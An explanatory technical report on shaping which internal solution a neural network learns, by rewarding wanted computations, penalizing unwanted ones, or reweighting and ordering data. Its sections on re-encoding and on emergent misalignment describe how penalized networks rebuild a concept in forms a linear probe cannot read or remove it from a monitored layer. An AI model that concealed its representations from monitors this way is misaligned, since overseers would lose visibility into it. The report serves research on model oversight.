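# Encouraging desired internal solutions versus prohibiting undesired ones in neural network training

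## Why the same training data can produce different internal solutions

A neural network can often fit its training data in more than one way. Two networks may give the same outputs on every training example but compute them differently, and then give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data. Developers who prefer one computation over another can make it easier to learn or reward it more, or they can penalize the computation they do not want and let training produce a different one.

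A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an input, it calculates layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. Training starts with random weights and uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually using a random batch of examples at each step.

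That procedure doesn't specify how the network arrives at its outputs. Modern networks tend to have more weights than training examples, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) points out that many different networks then reach zero loss, even on randomly labeled data. Which one training finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. A popular hypothesis is that gradient descent favors solutions of low complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes such a bias as soft, meaning that the network could represent any of the solutions but training favors some of them. A hard restriction would prevent the network from representing the others.

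A larger test set does not show which solution a network has learned if it comes from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that one training pipeline could produce many models with equally strong test scores but very different behavior in deployment. It documented this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and clinical risk prediction from health records. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, concluded that scores on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, traced these differences to the algorithms inside the networks and argued that testing alone therefore cannot assure safety.

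In this report, a "solution" means a way of computing the outputs that fits the training data and is implemented in a network's weights. A "mechanism" means the internal computation that produces a particular behavior.

### The bracket task

The cleanest demonstration comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Their networks read a string of up to 40 opening and closing parentheses and answer true or false. Write o(j) for the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, and c(j) for the number of closing ones. For a string of length n, two rules matter:

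- Equal-Count answers true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested answers true if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string "(())" passes both the Equal-Count and Nested rules, and "(()(" fails both. The string "))((" passes Equal-Count but fails Nested, because its closing parentheses come before its opening ones. Li and colleagues left all strings on which the rules disagree out of the training data. Half of their 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so the training labels were consistent with either rule.

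They trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the components that move information between positions), the strength of weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero), the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. They then tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as Equal-Count requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, but only three of those rejected all of them, as Nested requires.

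Another 18 networks classified the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, answering true if it was an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. This rule, which Li and colleagues call First-Symbol, gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks cannot have been using it in training. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the rule is left over from an early stage of learning, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but fails to on others.

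Which rule a network learned depended partly on its design. One-layer networks never learned Nested, and two-layer networks tended toward it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward Equal-Count but two-layer networks toward Nested, which makes it hard to call either rule simpler in general. Chance also mattered, since changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a network's score on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

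Li and colleagues found a similar split in another task, among 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network gets the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because both are "does". The two rules would produce different questions if a relative clause were attached to the subject, but no training example distinguished the rules.

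### Encouragement and prohibition

Suppose a developer wants Nested. Encouragement is an intervention that makes a named, wanted solution easier to learn or better rewarded. Prohibition is an intervention that penalizes or blocks a named, unwanted solution and leaves the replacement open. In their simplest forms both add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

Prohibition: L(w) + λ·U(w)

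Encouragement: L(w) − μ·V(w)

Here L(w) is the ordinary task loss of a network with weights w, U(w) measures how far the network uses the unwanted solution, V(w) measures how far it uses the wanted one, and the positive numbers λ and μ set the strength of the extra terms. Nested and Equal-Count both bring L close to zero, so even a modest extra term could determine which one the network learns.

Calculating U or V is difficult because the two rules give identical outputs on the training strings, so no measure based only on those outputs can distinguish them. The developer must either find new strings on which the rules disagree or look inside the network. One common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations. Another is a concept direction. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a concept direction is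 the direction in that space along which some concept is represented. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, gives the example of a language model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang. The model gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire breaks the weight update into labeled directions, some related to mathematics and others to pirates, so that a developer can see both things the model learned from the same text.

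A KL penalty, often added to the training objective, discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before the current round of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers commonly combine this penalty with the reward when they train language models on human preferences. The penalty neither encourages a desired solution nor prohibits an undesired one, because it doesn't target a particular solution.

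Developers can steer training toward one solution without adding a term to the loss. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how many networks learned each bracket rule by altering only the mix of training strings, all of which both rules still classified correctly. They start from a result in Bayesian statistics that, between two solutions of equal loss, the one that constrains the weights less tightly is more probable. Data that change how tightly each solution constrains the weights should therefore change which one the network learns. They note that some evidence supports the hypothesis that gradient descent follows the Bayesian prediction, but that it has not been proved. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the luck of the starting weights could decide which solution a network learned, so a developer might also steer training by choosing those weights deliberately.

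### Why the sign of the reward is not the difference

It is tempting to equate encouragement with positive rewards and prohibition with negative ones. A small calculation shows why that fails. Policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples an answer y, gives it a reward R(y), and moves the weights along R(y)·∇log π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of producing y and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. Subtract a constant b from every reward, and the expected update changes by −b times the average of ∇log π(y). That average is

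Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. So the constant has no effect on the expected update. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this as a routine way to reduce noise: subtract a baseline from the reward, and the expected gradient stays where it was.

Suppose a model chooses between two options, A (unwanted) and B (wanted). A developer could give a reward of +1 for B and 0 for A, or 0 for B and −1 for A. The second scheme lowers both rewards by 1, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so with only two options, discouraging A is the same as encouraging B.

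A third option, C, breaks the tie between the schemes. Let the model start with a probability of one third for each option, and treat the three scores from which it calculates those probabilities as the adjustable weights. The expected push on each score is then:

| Reward scheme | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for A | −2/9 | +1/9 | +1/9 |
| +1 for B | −1/9 | +2/9 | −1/9 |
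| −1 for A and −1 for C | −1/9 | +2/9 | −1/9 |

Suppose a network could learn solution A, B or C, and the developer wants B. Penalizing A doesn't favor B over C, whereas rewarding B does. Penalizing both A and C has exactly the same effect as rewarding B, even though every reward is then zero or negative. The two approaches therefore differ in whether the training signal identifies the wanted solution or only rules out an unwanted one. A developer who could list and penalize every alternative to B would be encouraging B.

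In practice, the remaining options rarely start out equally likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed that penalizing one option raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If A starts at 60%, B at 10% and C at 30%, a penalty on A raises C's score three times as much as B's, so C's lead widens. A KL penalty would temper this, since at the optimum B and C would keep the ratio they had in the reference model. However, Zhu and colleagues note that training for reasoning often uses a very weak KL penalty or none. In the bracket task, the one-layer networks of Li and colleagues ended at Equal-Count or First-Symbol and never at Nested, so penalizing Equal-Count in such a network would be more likely to produce First-Symbol than Nested.

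When the solutions that remain after ruling out undesired ones are good, however, a penalty may be enough. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model already strong in math, either by rewarding only its correct answers or by penalizing only its wrong ones. Its single-try accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 74.1% with rewards alone and to 75.7% with penalties alone. Given 256 tries per problem, the penalized model solved 96.9% of problems, the same as before training, while the rewarded model fell to 91.2%. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that rewards alone narrowed the range of outputs, and that training reward rose more slowly with penalties alone.

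These results complicate the two-option argument. Because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, the two objectives of Zhu and colleagues have the same expected gradient in theory, yet they produced different models. This is probably because real training does not follow the expected gradient. It uses a few sampled answers (eight per problem here) and makes several updates from each batch, so later updates use samples from a slightly outdated model. Developers usually correct for this with importance ratios, which reweight each sample, and then clip the ratios to keep them from growing too large. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that once the ratios are clipped or truncated, adding a constant to the reward changes the expected update.

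In the comments on Alex Turner's post *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, one commenter objected that the zero point of the reward should not matter if the difference in reward between two actions is fixed. The reply was that this is true of optimal policies, but that in policies actually produced by training, positive reward strengthens and generalizes the circuits behind an action, while negative reward weakens them. The mathematics experiments give this reply some support because the zero point affected the outcome of training, but they provide little evidence about which circuits changed.

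### What a developer has to know

Goodfire describes two familiar extremes. At one, a developer accepts any algorithm that gives the right outputs on the training data. At the other, the developer knows the right program well enough to write it by hand. Encouraging desired solutions and prohibiting undesired ones both fall in the wide range between these extremes, and they require different knowledge.

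To prohibit an unwanted solution, the developer needs a reliable way to detect it. A detector is often easier to obtain than a description of the desired solution. For example, a developer can recognize pirate talk and train against it without deciding how the model should talk instead. But the detector has to stay accurate while the network is trained against it, and a network can sometimes lower the penalty without giving up the unwanted computation.

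To encourage a solution, developers must specify it precisely enough to measure it or build it into the data. Nested can be defined in two lines, but it is still hard to recognize inside a network. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, separate the positions where o(j) < c(j) from the rest. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most of those strings had no such head. And when the researchers flattened the attention in networks with the most common type of these heads, the networks followed Nested more closely, so the heads had been interfering with the rule. A developer who had reasonably rewarded that attention pattern because it predicts Nested so well could have made the network follow Nested less closely.

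## How gradient descent responds to encouragement and to prohibition

Penalizing an unwanted solution changes the training objective from L(w) to L(w) + λ·U(w), where L is the task loss and U is the penalty. Each update then combines the gradient of L with λ times the gradient of U. If the unwanted solution would reduce the task loss, the gradient of L still pushes the weights toward it, while the penalty pushes them away.

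Suppose a model has one weight w and one input, which equals 3s when the right answer is s. The output is 3ws, so w = 1/3 fits perfectly. If s² averages 1, the squared-error loss is ½(3w − 1)². Adding a penalty of ½λw² moves the minimum to w = 3/(9 + λ), where the output is 9/(9 + λ) of the correct value. That is 90% when λ = 1 and 50% when λ = 9. A stronger penalty removes more of the behavior but leaves a larger error, and the gradient from that error keeps pushing the weight back up.

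If a second input also predicted s, the error could fall to zero with the penalized weight at zero, and nothing would push the weight back up. Even a weak penalty would then eventually remove the first input's contribution.

### Three ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a developer penalizes Equal-Count in the bracket task. Training can lower the penalty by producing Nested, the wanted rule. It can also produce another unwanted rule, such as First-Symbol. Or the network can keep comparing the totals but represent them in a form the penalty does not measure. The penalty falls in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from a low value which one happened.

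Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how the re-encoding happens in a two-layer linear model. The first layer turns the input into activations, and a head turns the activations into an output. At first the activations carry an unwanted feature u along one direction. The researchers then insert a projection P, which deletes that direction before the head reads the activations, and continue training. Write h for the head's weights, δ for the error in the output, and a for the vector that the first layer adds to the activations per unit of u. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

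−(Ph)·E[δ·u],

where E is the average over the training data. The factor Ph is the part of the head that still works after the projection. It isn't zero, because the head reads the wanted features through it. The factor E[δ·u] measures how far the error correlates with u, and it isn't zero either, because the output has just lost the part that depended on u. Neither factor depends on how much of the new encoding already exists. The network therefore starts to rebuild the concept at the very first step, in a direction that the head already reads. If the network had fitted the data without u, the error would not have correlated with u and there would have been no rebuilding.

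The projection blocks the gradient to the old encoding, so the encoding stays unchanged in the weights. Its contribution would return immediately if the developer removed the projection.

One response is to repeatedly find the new direction and delete it too. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small nonlinear network. When they updated the projection every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt an encoding that a linear probe could read. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the network still classified 80% of inputs correctly. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with u and 65.2% without it, so the network was clearly still using u. It had stored u roughly as a product with a wanted feature, c. If c is +1 or −1 equally often, u·c averages zero whatever the value of u, so a linear probe can't recover u from it. A later layer that also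 receives c can recover u by multiplying by c again, because u·c·c = u.

A network can also stop representing the concept in the penalized layer. Fel and colleagues observed this with penalties that multiply how strongly the concept is present by how strongly the output responds to it. The product is zero when either factor is zero, so removing the concept from the layer eliminates the penalty. The output then no longer depends on the concept at that layer, but the developer can't monitor the concept there.

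Rebuilding takes time, so a short training run can keep part of the benefit. In the linear model of Fel and colleagues, this works if the wanted features carry much of the same information as u. The network first reduces its error by relying more on those features while rebuilding u, then slowly shifts weight back to u. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment leaves the network's reliance on u at 53% of its original level, with only about 2% of the extra loss remaining. If the wanted features were unrelated to u, reliance on u would be back at 86% by the time the loss had recovered as much. In both cases, training to convergence restores the original reliance on u.

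### Not fighting gradient descent

Goodfire has a principle of not fighting gradient descent, and argues that many attempts to use model internals in training fail because they fight it. One example is projecting a concept's direction out of the gradient so that no update moves the model along that direction. If the model needs the concept to fit the data, this eventually fails because the model learns to express it another way. The arithmetic text in pirate slang is an example. A model that never learned the slang would predict the text badly, and removing the pirate directions from each update leaves that error in place. Rewriting the text in plain English would remove the source of the error, and so would supplying the pirate style from outside during training, so that the weights don't have to produce it.

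In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) starts from the idea that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. He concludes that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. If an acceptable solution also exists, the intervention need only be harder to break than that solution is to learn, which is much easier to achieve. The pirate projection has to be very robust because no solution predicts the slang without representing it, while a penalty on Equal-Count can be less robust because Nested fits the same data.

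Nanda offers this as an intuition and adds that it "somewhat" worked in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen concept directions from the activations during training. To apply the condition in advance, a developer would have to compare two difficulties that are both hard to measure. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides evidence on one of them. Training a language model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can produce broadly harmful behavior, called emergent misalignment. The paper found that models can also learn just the narrow task, but the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. An intervention against the general solution would have to work despite that advantage.

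### A linear example

A shortcut is a solution based on a cue that predicts the answer in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes models that detect grass instead of cows, or a metal token instead of pneumonia. It compares the preference for shortcuts to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, but notes that what makes a solution easy is hard to determine. In a linear model, what makes a solution easy can be calculated exactly.

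Let a signal s reach the model through three inputs: 3s, the shortcut; 1s, the intended cue; and 2s, a copy of the shortcut that the developer does not monitor. The target is s. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the output is (3w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃)·s, so the model fits the data whenever

3w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 1.

The shortcut alone fits with weights (1/3, 0, 0), the intended cue alone with (0, 1, 0), and countless mixtures fit as well.

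With squared error, the gradient is the current error multiplied by (3, 1, 2), so every update moves the weights along that one line. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the general rule that gradient descent on a linear model never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to the data. Starting from zero, the weights end at (3, 1, 2)/14. Multiplying each weight by its input shows that the shortcut contributes 9/14 of the output, the intended cue 1/14 and the copy 4/14. A cue's share is proportional to the square of its size, because a larger input both receives larger updates and has more effect on the output per unit of weight. These weights are called the minimum-norm fit because they have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit.

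The shortcut can be prohibited by forcing w₁ to stay at zero. Updates then move the other two weights in the direction (1, 2), and training ends at (0, 1/5, 2/5). The intended cue now supplies 1/5 of the output, more than it did without the ban, but the copy supplies the other 4/5. Using a penalty of ½λw₁² instead leads to the same weights for any positive λ, but more slowly if λ is small.

Training can instead encourage the intended cue by starting with its weight at 1 and the others at 0. The output is already s, so the error and gradient are zero and the weights don't change. This follows from a more general result. *Deep learning* (2021) states that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the fit closest to its starting point, wherever it starts.

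Suppose that, after training, the shortcut and its copy both reverse sign while the intended cue stays correct. The encouraged model still outputs exactly the right answer. The model trained from zero outputs −12/14 of the right answer and the model with the ban outputs −3/5 of it, so both have the wrong sign.

The example also illustrates Nanda's condition with numbers. Here training gets around the ban by using the copy, which is twice the size of the intended cue. If the copy were only 0.5s, then under the same ban it would supply 1/5 of the output and the intended cue would supply 4/5. Without a copy, the intended cue would supply all of the output, and the ban would work as well as encouragement.

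Unmonitored copies do occur in real networks. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that large vision models spread a concept over several redundant directions, so projecting out one direction does not eliminate the concept. On a test of recognizing blond hair in photographs of faces, projection scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement, while training the classifier on images with the unwanted concept altered scored 70.6.

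Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved a similar rule for linear classifiers with one intended cue and any number of shortcuts. Editing the training data to make a shortcut random drives its weight to zero and leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged. With noiseless data, each cue again counts in proportion to the square of its size. The classifier is right no matter which shortcuts mislead only if the intended cue counts for more than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example above, the intended cue counts 1 and the copy counts 4, so banning the shortcut alone isn't enough.

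A partial ban can even cause new errors. Suppose the copy misleads on some input while the shortcut is right. The cues add up to 9 + 1 − 4 = 6 before the ban, which gives the right answer, but to 1 − 4 = −3 after it, which gives the wrong one. Alavi found this effect in a network that classified bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled. The intervention was still worthwhile overall, since accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

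### After the ban is lifted

If the developer lifts the ban on w₁ and keeps training, the weights don't change at first. The model already fits the data, so its gradient is zero, just like the encouraged model's. Training on squared error alone would leave both solutions unchanged indefinitely.

A small weight decay changes that. Add ½ε(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) to the loss of both models, with ε close to zero. The task loss holds in place the part of the weights that lies along (3, 1, 2), because shrinking that part would create an error. The remaining part has no effect on the output, so weight decay shrinks it by a factor of e^(−εt) after training time t. That part contains everything that distinguished the two models from the one trained from zero:

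| Model | Shortcut | Intended cue | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from zero | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| Shortcut banned | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| The same, at time 1/ε after the ban ends | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| Started on the intended cue | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, at time 1/ε | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Either model, much later | 64% | 7% | 29% |

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows the same two stages in a nonlinear network with a weight decay of 0.001. The training loss fell almost to zero by time 1. Around time 1/ε the weights began to shrink, and by about time 100,000 they had drifted to a much smaller solution that still fitted the data and generalized much better. In the linear example, though, the smallest solution relies mostly on the shortcut, so the same drift makes the model worse.

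The developer can prevent the drift by keeping the encouragement in place, for example by freezing the weights or making weight decay pull them toward their starting values instead of zero. The drift may also be too slow to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, time 1/ε corresponds to a million updates. If a language model returns to an old solution within a few thousand updates of further training, weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause.

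### What the example leaves out

The example has three fixed inputs, so the developer could solve the problem by banning the copy too. But a deep network builds its own internal cues, so training can create another copy after the ban, as in the model of Fel and colleagues.

The example also uses squared error, which reaches exactly zero. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in correct answers. If s were a label of +1 or −1, the updates would still point along (3, 1, 2) but would never stop, so the encouraged model would eventually return to the original shares even without weight decay. The time this takes depends on the model's initial confidence. The shortcut supplies half of the output after about 6.5 units of training time if the intended cue starts with a weight of 1, but only after more than 10^18 units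 if it starts with a weight of 10.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same blocking effect in nonlinear networks. Once one feature classifies the examples correctly, those examples contribute little gradient, and the network may never learn the other features. This protects whichever solution the network learns first, whether it is the wanted one or a shortcut.

Adding layers to the network changes each cue's share of the output. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) compares how the coefficients change during training in several types of multi-layer linear network, starting from small and large weights. If each weight in the example is the square of a trainable number that starts at 0.01, it grows in proportion to its current size, so a cue with a small lead pulls further ahead. The shortcut then ends with about 96% of the output instead of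 64%. If the developer bans the shortcut, the copy gets over 99%, and the intended cue gets less than 1% instead of 20%.

Other regularizers favor other solutions. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyzes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their squares, as in weight decay. When a shortcut and a wanted feature are perfectly correlated, L1 can put all the weight on the shortcut. It would do so in the example above, because the shortcut needs the smallest weight to fit the data. L2 shrinks the shortcut's weight but can also shrink the weights of wanted features.

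Finally, the three cues never disagree in the training data. If the data also included one example in which the intended cue is right but the shortcut and its copy both have the wrong sign, fitting all the data would require w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + 2w₃ = 0. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are (0, 1, 0), so training from zero would end at the intended solution without any ban or special starting weights, and weight decay would help keep it there.

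## Choosing and ordering data to favor one mechanism

Developers may not know where to find a training example on which the wanted and unwanted solutions disagree, but they can still change how often or when ordinary examples appear in training.

Wang and Murfet developed a method for choosing the frequencies, which they call patterning. They describe it as the dual of interpretability, in which researchers start from a trained network and look for its internal structure. With patterning, a developer starts from the desired structure and calculates which data would produce it.

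### Why the looser solution wins

The calculation relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. The LLC is

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the remaining error. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks that range by a factor of √2, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of only 2^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. A huge network can therefore have a low LLC if many of its weights are idle or can compensate for one another.

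In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a solution depends on how well it fits and on how much volume it occupies. With n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the log odds of solution A against solution B are

n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n,

where L is the average loss per example. If A and B have equal loss, only the LLCs matter, and the odds are n to the power λ_B − λ_A. The bracket task has 200,000 training strings, so an LLC lower by 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1, and one lower by 0.5 would still give about 450 to 1.

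If the losses differ, the solution that fits better eventually becomes more probable, because n grows much faster than log n. But if A's loss is higher by 0.001 per example and its LLC is lower by 5, A remains more probable until there are about 54,500 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that training could therefore settle on a simple, misaligned solution even though the intended one fits the data better. They suggest that the number of training steps plays a role similar to n, so a network might use the simple solution for part of its training, provided that gradient descent follows the Bayesian prediction.

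### Measuring the effect of each example

Susceptibilities predict which changes to the mix of training data will raise the LLC of one solution or lower that of another. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as how much the loss rises when only one attention head's weights vary, and let μ be the average of φ over weights near the trained solution. The susceptibility of μ to a training example is the rate at which μ changes as that example's share of the data increases slightly.

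Retraining the network once per example would be far too slow. Wang and Murfet instead add random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights wander around the trained solution, and record φ and the loss on every example as they go. Up to a constant, the susceptibility is then

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L],

where ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The minus sign is there because giving an example more weight steers training away from weights that do badly on it. If φ is high at those weights, its average falls. The same wandering also yields an estimate of the LLC, since the loss rises more, on average, around a tightly constrained solution.

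The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per measured quantity and one column per example. If dh lists small changes to the weights of the examples, the measured quantities change by

dμ = χ·dh.

Patterning runs this backwards. The developer chooses the change dμ and calculates

dh = χ†·dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. Of all the data changes that would produce dμ, it picks the smallest.

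Here is a toy case with three training strings, in which the measured quantities are the LLCs of Nested and Equal-Count:

| Effect of more weight on | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of Nested | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| LLC of Equal-Count | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The equation gives dh = (−½, +½, 0) for lowering the LLC of Nested by 1 and raising that of Equal-Count by 1. String 3 keeps the same weight because it affects both rules equally. When the two rows have the same sum of squares, as they do here, the required change in each string's weight is proportional to the gap between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet use that gap as their practical method.

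Re-weighting the data cannot change a quantity that no example affects. If the examples affect the quantity only weakly, reaching the target requires a large change in the data, and the equation is accurate only for small changes.

### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a repeated phrase. Suppose "the cat" appeared earlier in the text and the model has just read "the" again. An attention head in an early layer has recorded which word came before "cat". A head in a later layer uses that record to find "cat" and predict it.

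The model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The researchers measured how susceptible each of the 16 heads was to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large sample of text. The second strongest pattern in these measurements corresponded to tokens that complete a repeated phrase. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each.

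With a multiplier of 0, the circuit almost never formed. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, it formed earlier, and its heads attended more strongly to the right positions. Models trained with the normal multiplier typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The changes had side effects. Among the models the researchers compared, the one with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original text, and the one with a multiplier of 0 had the highest. Removing the repeated phrases also somewhat changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

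The measurements also took a lot of compute. They used about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), roughly 500 times the 15 million or so used to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because training compute grows with the square of model size when developers also scale up the data, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only linearly. They also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

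For this circuit, a developer could probably have found the repeated phrases with a simple text search. Wang and Murfet made a manual edit of that kind in another experiment, replacing long runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the model no longer developed its usual organized response to such runs. The induction experiment is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities identify the right data than that a developer needs susceptibilities to find it.

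### Choosing between the bracket rules

The bracket task is a harder test because Nested and Equal-Count both classify every training string correctly, so no text search would reveal which strings favor one rule. Wang and Murfet took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the three that followed Nested most closely with the three that followed it least, and calculated the susceptibility gap for 1,024 training strings. Two kinds of string stood out:

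- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))".
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses are ahead in the running count at least as often as opening ones, as in "))()".

Both rules reject all of these strings. The susceptibilities predicted that adding almost-nested strings would raise the LLC of Nested, and that adding almost-equal strings would raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each, put them in place of other rejected strings, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. They then tested the networks on badly nested strings with equal counts, where Nested would score 1 and Equal-Count 0:

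| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Make Nested harder | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Make Equal-Count harder | Fell for both, but much more for Nested | 0.497 |

When the researchers suppressed Nested, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, the main alternative. Promoting Nested worked only partly. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare the added strings were in the original data. Of 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. The researchers added about twice as many almost-equal strings as almost-nested ones, but because almost-nested strings are rarer, the new datasets had roughly 70 times the usual number of them and only 20 times the usual number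 of almost-equal strings.

The starting point probably mattered too, because the original data already led to Equal-Count more often than to Nested. Eliminating Nested required a shift of only 0.31 in mean accuracy, while getting every network to learn Nested would have required a shift of 0.69. The almost-equal strings produced a shift of 0.19, more than half the size of the shift that eliminated Nested.

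The almost-equal strings also worked in an unplanned way. They were meant to make Equal-Count harder, which would have been close to a prohibition, but they made Nested easier, which is encouragement. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the linear equation. The networks still moved in the desired direction, but a developer trying to avoid a dangerous solution could not rely on this and would have to measure the LLCs again on the new data before training on it.

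Patterning also requires measuring networks that already implement each solution. Wang and Murfet identified these networks by testing them on the badly nested strings, which the training data left out. A developer who has such strings and knows the right answers could simply train on them. Patterning would be more useful when a developer can recognize the two solutions in finished networks but can't produce enough examples that tell them apart.

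### Showing the wanted features first

Developers can also control the order of the data. Curriculum learning usually means training on easy examples before hard ones. *Focus-and-Expand* (Arar, Fish and colleagues, 2020) orders the features instead. The method first shows the network only the wanted features of each image, then gradually restores the rest, either by blending the reduced image into the full one or by mixing in a growing number of full images.

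They tested the method on handwritten digits in which each digit tended to have its own color, so color was a shortcut. Training began with gray images, and the color faded in over 100 passes through the data. The researchers then tested the networks on digits whose colors did not help identify them. When the color cue in training was strongest, blending reached 86.4% accuracy, ordinary training reached 40.4%, and an earlier method that penalizes information about color in the activations reached 81.8%. With the weakest cue, blending reached 97.0%, ordinary training 85.3%, and the earlier method 96.1%.

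According to Arar and colleagues, the color needs to return gradually because a network handles a feature badly if it has never seen it. Restoring all the color at once would cause large errors, and training would in effect start again and could find the shortcut. The earlier linear example avoids this problem because a weight that starts at zero stays at zero while its input is missing. In a real network, the weights applied to color start at random values, so restoring the color disturbs the output. Restoring it in small steps lets training correct the disturbance while staying close to the solution it had found.

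However, color reached full strength only at the very end, so the networks had almost no time to return to the shortcut. These results are weak evidence that the desired solution would persist through longer training on the colored digits.

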